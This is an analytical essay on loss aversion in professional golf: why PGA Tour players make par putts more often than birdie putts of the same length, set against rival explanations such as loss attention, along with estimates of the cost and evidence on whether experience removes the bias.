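Yechiam and Hochman offer another explanation for why people often perform better when they might lose something. In their model, a loss or the threat of one briefly raises arousal and directs attention to the task. The person then acts less at random and responds more closely to all the payoffs, without giving losses extra weight. In a 2011 experiment, they had participants choose repeatedly between a button that won or lost 1 point and a button that won or lost 2. Participants picked the safer button 54 percent of the time, which was not a significant preference, but their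 pupils widened more and their hearts beat faster after losses than after equal gains.

In *Loss attention in a dual task setting* (2014), Yechiam and Hochman tested the model with 88 students. The basic task was to choose between two buttons 100 times, with three seconds for each choice. Both buttons won points for one group and lost points for the other, averaging about 15 points on one button and 17 on the other. Each payoff varied at random by a few points, so students had to find the better button by trial and error. Some students did only this task, while others also had to make a second choice, with higher payoffs, in the same three seconds. A further 48 students did both tasks without a penalty for running over time. The table gives the share of choices that went to the better button in the basic task.

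| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task alone | 81% | 73% |
| Both tasks, strict time limit | 56% | 79% |
| Both tasks, no penalty for slowness | 74% | 66% |

Losses improved performance only when attention was scarce. In a second experiment, Yechiam and Hochman put losses in the better-paid task and only gains in the minor one. Students picked the better option in the minor task 66 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent when neither task involved losses. This result is the hardest to explain by loss aversion, because the minor task had no losses.

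Yechiam and Hochman mention the golf study and suggest that golfers have distractions that draw their attention away from the game, which is when losses should help performance most. On this account, a par putt goes in more often because the threat of a bogey makes the player concentrate. Scientific American's *Golfers take par when they could do one better* quotes Justin Leonard, who has won a dozen PGA Tour events, as saying that par is usually acceptable when putting for birdie, but that a par putt brings "a greater sense of urgency". His remark is consistent with both loss aversion and increased attention.

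Replying to Gal and Rucker in 2018, Tory Higgins and Nira Liberman suggested that reference points can make people more sensitive to nearby differences without making losses weigh more than gains. If golfers were equally sensitive on both sides of par, they would try as hard on birdie putts as on par putts, and there would be no gap. If they treated par as a pass mark, they would try especially hard on par putts but not on bogey putts, since they would fall short of par even if they made them. Yet players make bogey putts about as often as par putts of the same length. That result fits better with players giving extra weight to every lost stroke, or paying extra attention whenever they risk a loss. Learning from earlier shots could also have helped on bogey putts, which tend to come after even more shots around the green.

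Several of the golf results fit loss attention about as well as they fit loss aversion. Players make larger left-right errors on birdie putts, as one would expect if they concentrate less on them. The gap also shrinks over the four rounds, which fits loss attention because players close to winning prize money on the last day may already be concentrating fully, so the threat of a bogey adds less. It is harder to explain through loss attention why players hit birdie putts more softly, because attention should make their putting more consistent, not more timid. But that difference is small and appears only on long putts.

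The two accounts differ most clearly on spillover. Yechiam and Hochman expect the heightened attention to last from a few seconds to several minutes and to carry over into the next task. If they are right, players should hit slightly better tee shots after a par putt than after a birdie putt of the same length. Loss aversion gives no reason to expect this difference. Pope and Schweitzer's comparison of consecutive holes cannot test this, because it sorts holes by score and not by the kind of putt that ended them. A fair comparison would also have to allow for form, since a player with a birdie putt has probably been hitting the ball well.

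## What does the gap imply for rational-choice models?

The gap conflicts with the assumption that professional golfers care only about their final total and so value every stroke equally. It does not show that they choose inconsistently. The golfer in Pope and Schweitzer's model chooses the level of effort that maximises his utility, as a standard economic agent would, and is unusual only in valuing his score against par on each hole. Someone who enjoyed a scorecard without bogeys might putt the same way without breaking any rule of consistent choice. So the finding counts against models in which professionals minimise strokes or maximise prize money, and less against the idea that they pursue their own aims sensibly.

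Even a player who wants only money should not value all strokes equally. Prizes depend on rank, so a stroke is worth most when many rivals have similar scores, and near the cut line it can decide whether a player wins any money. The principle that strokes count equally therefore applies only to putts that matter equally to a player's standing. Pope and Schweitzer's score control comes close to meeting this condition, because it compares only putts that would leave players on the same total.

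The control leaves out rivals' scores. Pope and Schweitzer considered using a player's distance behind the leader, but players start at different times, so someone can lead merely because others have not begun. For this omission to explain the gap, par putts would have to come when a stroke mattered more. That is unlikely, because the gap is largest in the first round, when the cut and the prizes are far off. Stone and Arkes (2016), in *Reference Points, Prospect Theory, and Momentum on the PGA Tour*, similarly limited their study to the first and third rounds because players are trying to make the cut late in the second round and to overtake particular rivals late in the fourth.

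### What the missed birdie putts cost

Players who completed all four rounds attempted 45.1 birdie putts per tournament. Using what they call their most conservative estimates, Pope and Schweitzer calculate that a player who made them as often as comparable par putts would save more than one stroke per tournament. They estimate that one stroke per tournament would have been worth an average of $640,896 over the year to the top 20 players of 2007, on earnings of just under $4 million. For Tiger Woods it would have been worth $945,532.

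Saving a whole stroke, though, requires a gap of at least 2.2 percentage points. The estimates that account for the approach shot are much smaller, and Pope and Schweitzer did not use them here. The table repeats the calculation with different gaps and scales the money in proportion.

| Gap (percentage points) | Strokes saved per tournament | Average gain, top 20 | Gain for Woods |
|---|---|---|---|
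| 2.8 (controlling for location) | 1.26 | $809,000 | $1,194,000 |
| 2.0 (the figure in their introduction) | 0.90 | $578,000 | $853,000 |
| 0.8 (accounting for the approach shot) | 0.36 | $231,000 | $341,000 |
| 0.6 (accounting for the approach shot) | 0.27 | $173,000 | $256,000 |

With the smaller gaps, a player would save roughly one stroke every three tournaments. That saving would still be worth a lot of money, but it is about a quarter to a third of the published figure.

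The value of a stroke also depends heavily on luck. With one fewer stroke per tournament in 2007, Jim Furyk would have earned 37 percent more and Adam Scott only 6 percent more, because the gain varies with how many rivals happened to finish just ahead of each player.

All these sums hold rivals' scores fixed. The total purse doesn't grow when players putt better, so the extra $12.8 million for the top 20 would have come from other players. If everyone improved equally, average winnings wouldn't change. Holding rivals' scores fixed is reasonable for measuring one player's incentive to improve, which is what matters to the argument that competition removes biases, but not for measuring what loss aversion costs golfers as a group.

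Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* brought the study to a much wider audience later in 2011. He puts the gap at 3.6 percent and writes that if Woods in his best years had putted as well for birdie as for par, he would have improved his average tournament score by one stroke and earned almost $1 million more per season. The 3.6 figure comes from the estimates that don't account for earlier putts and approach shots. The $1 million is what one stroke per tournament would have added to Woods's 2007 winnings, but the one stroke is an average for the tour and wasn't estimated from his own putting.

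Kahneman also leaves out Pope and Schweitzer's warning that concentration and effort may be limited, so players may be unable to hit every putt equally well. Business Insider India's *How Loss Aversion Screws Up Your Golf Game* (2013) reprinted his passage and concluded that "you should try harder all the time", which is possible only if concentration isn't limited.

### If concentration is limited

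Limited concentration does not by itself explain why players favour par putts. Suppose a player has a fixed amount of effort to divide among his putts and wants only to minimise his score. He should spend it where it adds most to his chance of success, until one more unit would add the same amount on every putt. Two equally difficult putts would then get equal effort, whatever their labels. A loss-averse player instead divides his effort so that

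λ · f′(effort on par putt) = f′(effort on birdie putt),

where f′ is again the gain in the chance of success from a little more effort. He therefore puts more into the par putt.

Scarcity does reduce what the player could gain by changing. Suppose he has 10 units of effort for one par putt and one birdie putt, and each goes in with probability 0.50 + 0.02√e, where e is the effort he puts into it. With λ = 2, he puts 8 units into the par putt and 2 into the birdie putt.

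| | Par putt | Birdie putt | Expected putts made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse split (8 and 2) | 55.7% | 52.8% | 1.085 |
| Even split (5 and 5) | 54.5% | 54.5% | 1.089 |

The gap is 2.8 percentage points, so Pope and Schweitzer's method would give a possible saving of 0.028 strokes. But splitting effort evenly between par and birdie putts takes effort away from the par putt, so the true saving is under 0.005 strokes, about a sixth as much. That fraction depends on how quickly the returns to effort diminish, which nobody has measured for putting.

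It is also unclear whether concentration is scarce in this way. Golfers spend most of a round walking and waiting, so a few seconds of extra care over one putt would not necessarily leave them with less concentration for the next. The extra effort also doesn't seem too great for the reward. Taking one stroke fewer in a tournament was worth about $27,000 to the average top-20 player in 2007, so closing a gap of 0.7 percentage points would have been worth about $190 per birdie putt, enough for most people to concentrate a little harder.

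### Would a player without loss aversion score better?

In Pope and Schweitzer's model as they wrote it, a player who lost his loss aversion would take more strokes. Reducing λ to 1 lowers the stake of a par putt, and the player's effort with it, but leaves birdie putts unchanged. The worked example from the first section, in which effort equals the stake, gives these success rates:

| Player | Stakes (birdie, par) | Birdie putts made | Par putts made |
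|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 1, 2 | 53% | 56% |
| No loss aversion | 1, 1 | 53% | 53% |
| Equally keen on both | 2, 2 | 56% | 56% |

The published cost is the extra money a loss-averse golfer would earn if he cared about making birdies as much as he already cares about avoiding bogeys. To measure the cost of loss aversion itself, one would compare him with a player without loss aversion, and in this example that player scores worse.

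However, setting the weight on gains at 1 is only a convention. The theory fixes only the ratio of the two weights, so one could equally hold the weight on losses at 2 and remove loss aversion by raising the weight on gains to 2. Birdie putts would then improve, as Pope and Schweitzer assume. The putting data show only the difference between the two kinds of putt, not which of them loss aversion changes. Kahneman's explanation is that players' aversion to a bogey makes them concentrate harder on par putts. If so, loss aversion saves them strokes rather than losing them the million dollars.

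Better scores also might not make the player better off. In the example, raising effort on a birdie putt from 1 to 2 saves 0.03 strokes but adds 0.045 to the disutility of effort, so it is worthwhile only if the player values a stroke at more than 1.5 units of utility. Professionals may well value it that highly, given the prize money, but the model doesn't specify how much a stroke is worth.

### Does experience remove the bias?

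Levitt and List expected experience to weaken biases, and Pope and Schweitzer offer professional golf as a counterexample. Of their 421 players, 94 percent had a lower success rate on birdie putts than on par putts from the same distance. The size of a player's gap was not significantly related to his 2007 world ranking (p = 0.90). But these individual estimates control only for distance, so they include the effect of what players learn from earlier putts and chips, which alone could give nearly every player a gap.

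The ranking result is also weak evidence about experience. A ranking measures success, and a young star can rank above a veteran. More importantly, every player in the sample had at least 1,000 recorded putts on the PGA Tour. Without data on novices, we can't rule out that experience had already removed most of a much larger gap.

List's experiments include novices. In one that Kahneman describes, visitors to a sports-card convention received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap it for the other. If owning the gift made no difference, about half should have swapped. Only 18 percent of inexperienced traders did, compared with 48 percent of experienced ones.

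In 2011, List reported an experiment that assigned trading experience at random. He recruited 60 people who had never traded regularly at a card show near Chicago, and gave half of them about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, with lottery tickets for every trade they made. At the start, 10 percent of this group and 13 percent of the others swapped a gift. Six months later, the figures were 55 and 21 percent. List cautions that the samples were small and that the people he rewarded for trading may have thought he wanted them to trade. Still, random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to the kind of person who takes up trading.

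Experience did not have this effect when the choice involved risk. Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, had 54 people from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students play nine rounds of a lottery. In each round they could bet up to 100 units, with a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a two-thirds chance of losing it. Some bet one round at a time, while others set a bet for three rounds together and saw only the combined result.

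A loss-averse person who brackets narrowly should bet more when the rounds come in blocks of three. Someone who judges each round alone will accept the lottery only if λ is below 1.25, but someone who judges three rounds together will accept it up to 1.56. The students bet an average of 51 units one round at a time and 62.5 in blocks of three. The traders bet 45 and 75, so the arrangement affected them more. Haigh and List had expected the opposite, and suggest that people may use different mental processes for risky and riskless choices.

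Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, found a similar pattern among professional currency traders who did not know they were in an experiment. The traders tried out a new trading platform for two weeks, and some saw prices every second while others saw them every four hours. Those who saw prices less often invested 33 percent more in the risky fund, and even traders with many years of experience showed this effect. Profits were also 53 percent higher in the group that saw prices less often, but this is less informative because the researchers had designed the fund to rise.

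So golf is not the only setting in which experts keep their biases. Golfers may keep theirs partly because they get poor feedback. A card dealer who refuses a good swap can see what he gave up, but a golfer who misses a birdie putt can't tell whether more effort would have holed it. A top player attempts about 1,000 birdie putts in a season. Even if he could compare them with 1,000 equally difficult par putts, the standard error of the difference in success rates would be about 2 percentage points. He couldn't detect a gap of 0.7 points, and he could easily overlook one of 2.8.

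### How narrowly do players bracket?

Pope and Schweitzer assume that players judge each hole separately, but players do not always do so. Stone and Arkes quote Phil Mickelson, who said he played safe on a 12th hole because he was three under par and didn't want one hole to hurt his round. Stone and Arkes tested whether players also measure themselves against par over the last hole, the round and the tournament. They used about 1.4 million records of a player completing a hole in the first or third round of a PGA Tour event between 2003 and 2014.

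Players who were under par on any of these measures were less likely to score under par on the next hole, the opposite of a hot streak. Those slightly under par seemed to protect their gain by playing more cautiously, while those further under par seemed to relax and put in less effort. Players who were over par did not show a corresponding improvement. In the first round, they took more risks, which made scores both above and below par more likely. In the third round, players who were over par for the tournament played worse, which Stone and Arkes attribute to a spell of poor form.

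Comparing players with their own averages can create a false pattern of this kind, because a good hole raises the average and makes the remaining holes look worse. Stone and Arkes reduced the problem by dropping groups with fewer than 50 holes, and their results stayed roughly the same when they changed the cutoff. The effects are small in any case. Over a full round they mostly come to less than 0.1 strokes, although in the third round they add 0.17 strokes for a player who starts five under par and 0.23 for one who starts five over.

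Some earlier results therefore still affect players at the next tee, so it is too simple to assume that they judge each hole entirely separately. But for putts, Stone and Arkes found that par on the current hole was by far the strongest reference point, while wider reference points mattered more for drives and approach shots. This supports Pope and Schweitzer's use of the simpler assumption for the strokes they studied. Having several possible reference points also makes prospect theory harder to test in golf generally, because a researcher who chooses among the hole, the round and the tournament after seeing the results can explain almost any pattern.

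McFall found that golfers played more aggressively after a penalty, which is a related problem for the standard model. The penalty stroke counts whatever the player does next, so a player trying to minimise his score should consider only the shots still available to him. If he gambles to win back par on that hole, he is treating a sunk cost as recoverable.

Amateurs also seem to treat holes that are going well differently from holes that are going badly. Sachau, Simmering and Adler (2012), in *A Birdie in the Hand*, asked over 2,100 keen recreational golfers to choose between shots in situations described relative to par. The golfers accepted more risk when facing a likely bogey than a likely par or birdie. Skill had not removed this tendency, as better players accepted more risk for a likely bogey than weaker players did. However, better players also have a greater chance of making a difficult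 shot.

When Sachau and colleagues asked for the "smart" course of action, the golfers picked the safer shot. They were answering a survey, with no score at stake, and the safer shot doesn't always save strokes. But their answers suggest that golfers who gamble to avoid a bogey often act against their own judgement, which is harder to reconcile with rational choice than a stable preference for avoiding bogeys.
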